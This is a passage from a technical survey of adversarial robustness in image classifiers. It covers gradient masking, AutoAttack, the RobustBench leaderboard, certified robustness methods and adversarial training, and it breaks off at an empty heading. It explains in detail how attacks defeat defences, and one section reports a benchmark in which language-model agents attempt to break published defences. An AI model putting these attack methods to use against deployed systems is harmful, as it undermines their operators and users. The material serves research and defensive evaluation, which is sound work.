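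This enlargement defeated the earlier attacks. If the correct label's logit is 5 higher than the next, the probability of a wrong label is about 0.7%, and the gradient shows how to change the input to increase it. If the gap is 500, the probability is about 10^−217, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it cannot make progress. But multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which is largest, so the model still makes the same mistakes on the same inputs.

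This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits instead of the probabilities, succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. For a randomly chosen wrong label, the average L2 distance was 0.60 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network and 0.33 on the ordinary one. Distillation had therefore moved adversarial examples a little further from the original images, but much less than the reported attack success rate of 0.5% suggested. Dividing the logits by 100 again made the 2013 attack succeed but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

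Gradients can become useless in other ways. A defence may round each pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image, so a tiny change either has no effect or causes a sudden jump. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the network's output but leave it out when calculating the gradient. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next, but the attacker can average it over many runs.

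Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described these remedies in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Later counts of the broken defences differ slightly. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) gives seven, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives eight.

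After 2018, more researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke all thirteen of the defences they examined that had been tested this way. They chose the defences partly for their teaching value, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

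### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and the inventors of a defence have little incentive to try hard to break it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) offered a standard test with no settings to adjust. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

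Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image found so far. They also replaced cross-entropy with a ratio of logits:

loss = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

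For logits of 8, 5 and 2, with the correct label first, this gives −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the result, so enlarging the logits no longer masks the network's gradients.

Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did. On 43 networks trained against L∞ changes, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the new loss.

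AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with the logit ratio, aimed at each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which searches for the nearest mistake, also aimed at nine wrong labels.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the network's output scores. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

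The table shows why one attack is not enough. It compares the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with two 2020 networks, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues, at a limit of about 8/255. Each figure is the accuracy after the attack.

| | Mądry | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.3% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, logit ratio | 44.3% | 0% | 32.3% |
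| FAB | 44.8% | 0% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack, all four | 44.0% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Reported by the inventors | 47.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

The cross-entropy attack found almost no adversarial examples for Pang's network, while the logit-ratio attack reduced its accuracy to zero. FAB failed completely against Xiao's network, where the gradient-free attack did best.

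Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, the original figure was lower by only 0.03 points and came from an attack that required much more computation.

AutoAttack's figures are still only upper bounds. Croce and colleagues later ran Square Attack on Xiao's network from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. He also cites 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that use an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it. The apparent robustness of these defences collapsed once the attacker calculated gradients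 through the generator correctly and sampled its randomness properly.

### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and eight co-authors collected the lessons of the broken defences in a 2019 guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The main rules that researchers now try to follow are:

- State the perturbation set and what the attacker knows, and let the attacker know how the defence works.
- Design an attack for the particular defence as well as running the standard ones.
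- Count an image as a success for the defence only if it survives every attack.
- Look for signs of masked gradients. Many steps should do at least as much damage as one, and an attack without gradients should not do better than one that uses them.
- Raise the limit until the network fails. If it never does, the attack is faulty.

The third rule stops a defence from benefiting from weak attacks. If two attacks each fool a network on a different 30 of 100 images, averaging their results gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the network withstands both attacks on only 40 images. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper's result of 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7, which was measured using only the fast gradient sign method. Applying the last rule would have revealed the problem. With any limit above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell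 the images apart.

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could overestimate their models' robustness. New papers often report results for several attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, gives results for the fast gradient sign method, PGD at two step counts, Carlini and Wagner's loss and AutoAttack.

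Some researchers have looked for further warning signs in the path that PGD takes through the ball. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* recorded this path for 3,000 clothing images on each of three small networks, one ordinary and two adversarially trained. With an attack limit of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the path (0.388 and 0.440) and similar accuracies (73% and 75%). Their accuracies at a limit of 0.2 were 8% and 68%, but comparing these with the losses is less informative than it may seem, because the losses were measured at the smaller limit.

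At the first step, the agreement between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for one trained network and 0.20 for the other, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The two networks were almost equally robust at that limit, so a steady gradient is not a reliable sign of robustness. The number of steps before the first mistake was more informative. The ordinary network usually failed at once, while the trained networks classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The evidence covers only one small architecture and one simple dataset.

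### RobustBench and its records

RobustBench turned this kind of testing into a public competition. On its best-known leaderboard, a network classifies CIFAR-10 test photographs into ten classes while an attacker changes each colour value by up to 8/255. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted scores. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, the maintainers also publish the lower accuracy under that attack.

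The leaderboard's maintainers admit only networks that AutoAttack can test properly. An entry must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output whenever it receives the same image, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. It must also have a public paper, and its developers must share the trained weights with the maintainers. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard by excluding some defences that might work, but they accepted a narrower leaderboard to keep it reliable. As an extra check, the software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

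Stronger attacks have made little difference to the scores of the leading networks. The top entry in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% when its developers added another attack. Other attacks might still succeed on the remaining images, but a drop of 0.02 points is a much better sign than the 30-point gaps that Croce and Hein found elsewhere.

All the record holders below used some form of adversarial training. The record passed from Mądry's group to groups led by Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Zekai Wang and Peng, and then to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Croce and Hein measured the 2017 and 2019 scores in later tests.

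| Year of paper | Group | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Gowal | 65.9% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.6% |
| 2023 | Wang | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Peng | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.7% |

The record rose by more than 15 points in the first two years and by about 14 in the next five. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network in first place. The leaderboard does not systematically compare its entries with ordinary networks, so readers can't easily see how much accuracy the robust ones lose on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) sets out to make this comparison.

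### Scaling up, and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, wanted to know whether the problem was simply a lack of computation. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. The images came from seven versions of image generators that differed in quality. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from the size of the network and the amount of data. For perfect artificial images, one of them is

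loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E never shrinks, so it sets a floor under the loss. With poorer images, both B and E are larger.

According to the formula, developers with more computation should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times more computation, each should grow roughly tenfold. The previous record holders had used too large a network and too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation as Wang's group to train a network less than a third of the size. It scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network.

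A larger run, with 500 million training samples, produced the record of 73.71%, along with 93.68% on unaltered photographs. The paper describes the record as a gain of three percentage points, which is the gain over Wang's network. The gain over Peng's slightly better network is 2.6 points.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect artificial data. Matching estimated human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times the computation used to set the record. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 some 3,000 years. These predictions are very uncertain because they extend so far beyond the data, and they apply only to the architecture and training method used in the experiments.

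To find out why there might be a ceiling, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, labelled them too. The three people then labelled the unaltered originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images, so the attacks had made the images harder for people as well.

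The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. They were not shown the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. If they had labelled all of those correctly too, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, an optimistic estimate that is close to the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. The paper's figure of about 10% is the average human error rate, which also includes mistakes on valid images. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. In others, people could no longer make out an object.

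### What a solved benchmark would look like

RobustBench's maintainers chose a limit of 8/255 on the assumption that changes of this size don't alter an image's true label. That assumption now looks false for some CIFAR-10 photographs. The problem became visible only as networks improved, because ordinary networks fail under much smaller changes, while fooling a fairly robust one requires changing what the picture seems to show.

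A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible goal, because a network could reach it only by labeling images "horse" when people no longer see a horse in them. Tramèr and colleagues found this excessive stability in networks trained on handwritten digits. If the ceiling is about 90%, a score of 97% would be a reason to suspect the same problem.

But the ceiling leaves most of the gap unexplained. Without the 727 invalid images, the record network scores 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so the network is still 17 points behind, almost the same as before. Even 79.49% may be too high, because AutoAttack stops testing an image once it finds a perturbation that fools the network, and that perturbation may make the image invalid. If another perturbation would have fooled the network and left the object recognisable, removing the image removes a real failure from the score.

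Removing invalid images from the benchmark is also difficult, because the attack produces different altered images for each network and people would have to check them again for every new entry. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images, but that requires a way to measure what people see, which norms were supposed to make unnecessary. Their study used three labellers from the research team, which is enough to show that invalid images exist at 8/255 but not to estimate the human score to within a few points.

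### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which limits how many defences researchers can test with them. AutoAdvExBench measures whether an AI agent, a language model that can write and run programs, could carry out these attacks instead. The agent receives 1,000 images and the code of a published defence, sometimes with the paper that describes it. It has to return versions of the images, altered within the usual limits, that the defended network misclassifies. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the network's accuracy to below half its original value.

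Carlini and colleagues wanted defences as their inventors had released them. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and linked to code. Most of the implementations no longer ran, even after a few hours of work on each, which left 51 from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 tidier versions from a self-study course.

In early 2025, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises, or 75%. Its success rate on the real defences was far lower, though the paper gives it as 13% in one place and 17% in another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the 51 real defences, or 21%. The agents often failed before they could begin the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16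 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

These scores come from models several generations old and are probably a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The benchmark will remain easy to score, since anyone can run the defended network on the returned images and count the mistakes. An attack that breaks a defence is valid however the agent found it. As with any other attack, failure may mean that the defence is robust or that the agent did not search well enough.

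## Proving that no small change alters the answer

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a model's answer on a given input. It rules out every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it gives the same wrong answer for every image within the limit.

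Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which they can prove that no change of size up to ε alters the label. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a network may be robust on an image even if no one can prove it. An attack gives an upper bound. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack fools it on 200 of those, and a proof method certifies 600 of the remaining 700. The robust accuracy is then between 60% and 70%, because the status of 100 images is unknown.

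*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for two networks. The program α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with an L∞ limit of 2/255. For a seven-layer network, it certified 66.04% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The certified accuracies differ by almost six percentage points, but the ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust.

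### Exact verification

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Once it is clear which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The network answers "positive" if the score s is above 0. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.2. To check whether the answer stays the same for every input within 0.1 of 0.5, an exact verifier splits the interval [0.4, 0.6] into cases. The first neuron is on throughout the interval, and the second is on only above 0.5.

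- If x is at most 0.5, then s = x − 0.3, which is between 0.1 and 0.2.
- If x is above 0.5, then s = x − (2x − 1) − 0.3 = 0.7 − x, which is also between 0.1 and 0.2.

The score is never below 0.1, so the answer is always "positive".

The proof is difficult because there are so many cases to check. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90. Reluplex, a solver that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of them by checking a neuron's on and off cases separately only when it cannot settle the question otherwise. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method keeps the number of cases manageable on every network. Reluplex is complete, meaning that with enough time it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

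Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes each. They ran on newer hardware and used a better strategy, branch and bound. This strategy first quickly computes bounds on the output, then splits the problem into cases only if those bounds are too loose.

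### Interval bounds

The simplest low-compute method for finding bounds is interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. The table shows the result for the two-neuron network when x is in [0.4, 0.6].

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| 2x − 1 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| h₂ | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.2] |
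| s | [−0.1, 0.3] | [0.1, 0.2] |

The bounds on each neuron are exact, but the bounds on the score s are too wide. To get the lower bound of −0.1, the method subtracts the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁. No single input produces both, because h₁ is lowest at x = 0.4 and h₂ is highest at x = 0.6. The interval for s includes negative numbers, so the method can't certify the answer, even though the answer never changes.

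Interval bounds do succeed for a smaller ball. With x in [0.45, 0.55], the bounds on s are 0.05 and 0.25. The largest ε they can certify is just under 0.067, although the nearest input with a different answer is 0.2 away. In a deep network the bounds usually loosen with every layer, so they tend to be useful only if developers have trained the network to keep them tight. Their advantage is speed, since computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice.

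Linear bounds are tighter because they remember how each neuron depends on the input. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. Substituting z = 2x − 1 turns this line into x − 0.4, so h₂ is at most x − 0.4. The score is therefore at least

x − (x − 0.4) − 0.3 = 0.1

The x cancels out, which proves that the answer is "positive" without any splitting. α,β-CROWN works on this principle, adjusting the slopes of such lines to make the bounds as tight as it can. Where the bounds still fail to prove the answer, it splits neurons into cases and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor.

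### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly anywhere. Suppose that changing the input by an L2 distance of ‖δ‖ never moves the list of output scores by more than L‖δ‖. Let M be the margin, the difference between the highest score and the second highest. An attacker has to reduce this margin to zero. The most efficient way is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which moves the list of scores by

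√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2

The attacker therefore needs L‖δ‖ ≥ M/√2, so the answer cannot change within a distance of

radius = M/(√2 · L)

If the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Computing it requires running the network only once.

The formula is only useful if L is known and small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe value for L, but it is often far too large. In the two-neuron network, the first layer can stretch a change by √5 and the second by √2, for a product of about 3.16. Because the network has a single score, the certified radius at x = 0.5 is 0.2/3.16, or 0.063. The true distance is 0.2, since s never changes faster than x does. For AlexNet, whose layers had a product of roughly 790,000 in the 2013 experiments, even a margin of 10 would give a radius below 0.00001.

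The remedy is to build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues compare an orthogonal network with an ordinary one on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network's margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The orthogonal network's margin falls so slowly that the certified radius is about 0.24.

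Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) changed each matrix by a small rotation at every training step and corrected the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. They also replaced convolutions, the operations that normally combine neighbouring pixels, with a step that shifts some of the features by one position. They proved that, on a single channel, a convolution that preserves all distances can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Their largest network has two billion weights.

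Attention, the central operation in today's language models, does not fit this scheme because it multiplies parts of the input by each other. Its output can therefore change arbitrarily fast, and no finite L exists. Researchers have designed substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

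Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 how to get certificates without analysing the network at all. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. If p is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, and p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

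radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The noisy copies of nearby images have largely overlapping distributions, so the vote can't change suddenly from one image to the next. Brau and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz condition. If p(x) is the winning label's true share at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the image moves by δ, whatever network is used. Its value at the moved image is therefore at least Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ. The label keeps its majority as long as this bound is above 0, so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p(x)). The worst case is a network with a flat boundary, where the same formula links rare errors in noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example.

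The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original network, which may be as fragile as before. It is also statistical, because p has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label and we allow a 0.1% chance of error, p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, and the radius with σ = 0.5 is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 1.91. A larger σ increases the radius without requiring more copies, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures and makes more mistakes.

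The method requires many runs, but it works with any classifier, however large. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the runs are less of a burden than they seem, because a developer can spread them over any number of processors.

### What researchers can certify in 2026

The table gives results for the seven-layer network that α,β-CROWN checked, a similar network for TinyImageNet (a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller pictures), and LipNeXt. The limits can be compared only when they use the same norm.

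| Test set | Method | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | L∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | L∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | α,β-CROWN | L∞, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
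| ImageNet | LipNeXt | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At an L∞ limit of 8/255, the certified accuracy of 35.5% is less than half the 73.7% that the best network on RobustBench scores under attack. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the photographs, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%, and loose proofs do not explain the difference. As far as anyone can measure, networks trained to be easy to verify are less robust than the best networks without proofs.

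Hu and colleagues report ImageNet gains of 8 percentage points at ε = 1 and 3 points at ε = 36/255 over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks. The 8-point gain is over a network about one fortieth the size of LipNeXt, their own network. At ε = 36/255, an earlier network trained with extra computer-generated images reached 40.7%, only half a point less than LipNeXt.

Randomized smoothing does better on ImageNet. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put an image generator in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the added noise, and certified 71% of photographs at an L2 distance of 0.5. LipNeXt certified 41.2% at less than a third of that distance, but its guarantee is not statistical and takes only one run of the network.

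The yearly VNN-COMP competition compares programs that verify networks. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 programs in 2026. Teams gain 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 with no penalties. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from their instructions.

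One set of 60 problems used the certified networks in the table and their wider versions, with the same L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255. The organisers deliberately included hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. Another set of 200 problems used two small attention-based networks for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of these, while ACT, a program that came tenth overall, reported a proof in all 200.

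ACT's perfect score is hard to interpret. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they accept a claim of robustness unless another program produces a valid counterexample. For these 200 cases, the designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a program that always answered "robust" would probably have scored full marks too. ACT may have found real proofs, but it received ten penalties on other problems.

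### Errors in the certifying programs

Even when a theorem about a network is correct, flaws in the program that applies it can produce false certificates. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found such flaws in GloRo, a widely used certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at an L2 distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

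Errors often come from the method for estimating L. The usual procedure approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the true constant is 1.25 and the estimate is 1, the program overstates the radius by 25%. Rounding errors can also inflate the radius, and LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes them larger.

Verifier developers have begun to test for such errors. VNN-COMP now includes networks with deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. On these networks, NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every claim of robustness to come with a written proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

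### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a correct certificate offers less security than its name suggests. Papers often describe the certified radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. That description assumes that the input is an unaltered image with the right label, but a system in use can't verify this, and an adversarial example can also be certified.

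A verifier can certify that a wrong answer is stable, as the two-neuron network shows. Suppose the true answer is "positive" and an attacker moves the input from 0.5 to 0.85. The score becomes −0.15, the network answers "negative", and a verifier can correctly certify that the answer stays the same for every input within 0.15 of the attacked one. The certificate doesn't reveal the attack. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that always returns the same label with 75% of the vote. Randomized smoothing would certify every answer it gives, at a radius of about 0.67σ.

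They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip the region where adversarial examples cannot exist and search just outside it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their objection about norms can be put into numbers. An L2 radius of r guarantees robustness to L∞ changes only up to r/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For a 224-by-224 color photograph, √n is about 388, so LipNeXt's certificates at an L2 distance of 1 cover L∞ changes of about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantee does not cover rotations large enough to matter. Cullen and colleagues argue that if buyers hear the word "guarantee" and drop other precautions, the result may be "security theater".

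The two sides disagree about how to present the results, but hardly at all about the mathematics. Brau and colleagues, who build such networks, say that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness, and that certifying correctness would require already having the true answer. Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They also consider the reply that certificates are currently meant for specialists who understand their limits, but think the wording will mislead people outside the field.

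A stronger reply is that distance is the same in both directions. Suppose a hospital receives a scan with a certified radius of 0.5 and has good reason to believe that nobody could have altered it by more than that. The original scan then lies inside the certified ball, so the network would have given it the same answer. The certificate shows that any such tampering made no difference to the answer, though not whether the scan was tampered with. In the example above, the attacker moved the input by 0.35, more than twice the certified 0.15, so the original lay outside the ball. The hospital therefore needs a reliable limit on how far an attacker could have moved the scan, which a proof about the network can't provide.

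### Single points and the whole input space

A certificate for one photograph establishes local robustness, meaning that the answer is constant around that photograph. Global robustness would require the same for every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that no classifier with real-valued inputs achieves it unless it gives every input the same answer. If two inputs have different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. Inputs with different labels then lie within any distance ε of that point, however small.

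Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier trained on five numbers, which answers 0 below about 0.6946 and 1 above it. The training example closest to this boundary is 0.7, so a researcher who checked only the training examples would declare the classifier robust for any ε below 0.0054. But at 0.6946 it is not robust for any ε. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that testing sampled points, as VNN-COMP does, is misguided and that claims of certified robustness are inaccurate.

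The proof is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. Every useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and a certificate for one photograph does not apply to the boundary where the answer changes. The definition of certified robustness that they criticise requires a constant answer within "some set" around each input. They read this set as a ball of the same size everywhere, but Lipschitz bounds and randomized smoothing give each input its own radius, which shrinks to zero at the boundary.

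Certified accuracy also supports a statistical claim about new inputs. If 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs have certificates, the share among new photographs from the same source is very probably within about one percentage point of 66%. Izza and Marques-Silva object that the inputs a system receives in use may come from a different source, and that unlikely inputs are still possible. Both points are fair, and they apply equally to ordinary accuracy.

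Letting the classifier abstain makes a form of global robustness possible. GloRo adds an extra "don't know" label, which the network outputs whenever the certified radius is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, the two-neuron network would answer "positive" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "negative" below 0.2 and above 0.8, and abstain in between. Then no two inputs within 0.1 of each other, anywhere in the input space, get contradictory answers. The network gives no answer in the gaps, so it is useful only if real inputs seldom fall there.

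*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires a stable answer only where the network's confidence is high enough. Its verifier considers every possible input, including meaningless noise. Nobody has a formal description of which inputs are meaningful images, so the paper uses the larger set of all confidently classified inputs. If the network classifies noise confidently, its answer must be stable there too.

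## Training models to the definition, and its cost in accuracy

Attacks and certificates both assess a network after training. Developers can also build the definition of robustness into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over training examples of [the largest loss(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε]

The expression in brackets is the attacker's problem from the earlier sections, and the developer looks for weights that keep its value low. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training. If the largest loss in the ball around an image is below 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no attack within the limit can succeed. The problem has the same mathematical form as the courier's problem from robust optimisation, except that the developer chooses weights instead of roads.

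### Logistic regression, where the worst case has a formula

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues derived an exact formula for the largest loss in logistic regression, the kind of two-class linear model used earlier to illustrate the fast gradient sign method. The model's score is w·x + b, and its labels y are +1 and −1. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^−m).

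Changing feature i by δᵢ changes the margin by y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Under an L∞ limit the attacker can choose each δᵢ freely between −ε and ε, so the most damage feature i can do is to lower the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up the features gives

worst-case margin = m − ε‖w‖₁

worst-case loss = log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The formula printed in the paper is correct only for examples labelled +1.)

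Suppose an example labelled +1 has the features (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), b is 0 and ε is 0.2. The table compares two sets of weights.

| | w = (2, 0, 0, 0) | w = (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2 | 4 |
| Worst-case margin | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.184 | 0.220 |

In this example, ordinary training favours the weights spread over four features because their loss is lower. Worst-case training favours the single large weight because an attacker gains a little from every feature the classifier uses.

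The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the penalty reduces the margin, so it hardly matters once the margin is large. With a margin of 10 and a penalty of 1, the loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.00012, whereas weight decay would add the full 1. The penalty does matter for a model too weak to fit its data, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training would make such a model fit even worse.

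### Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues fixed it

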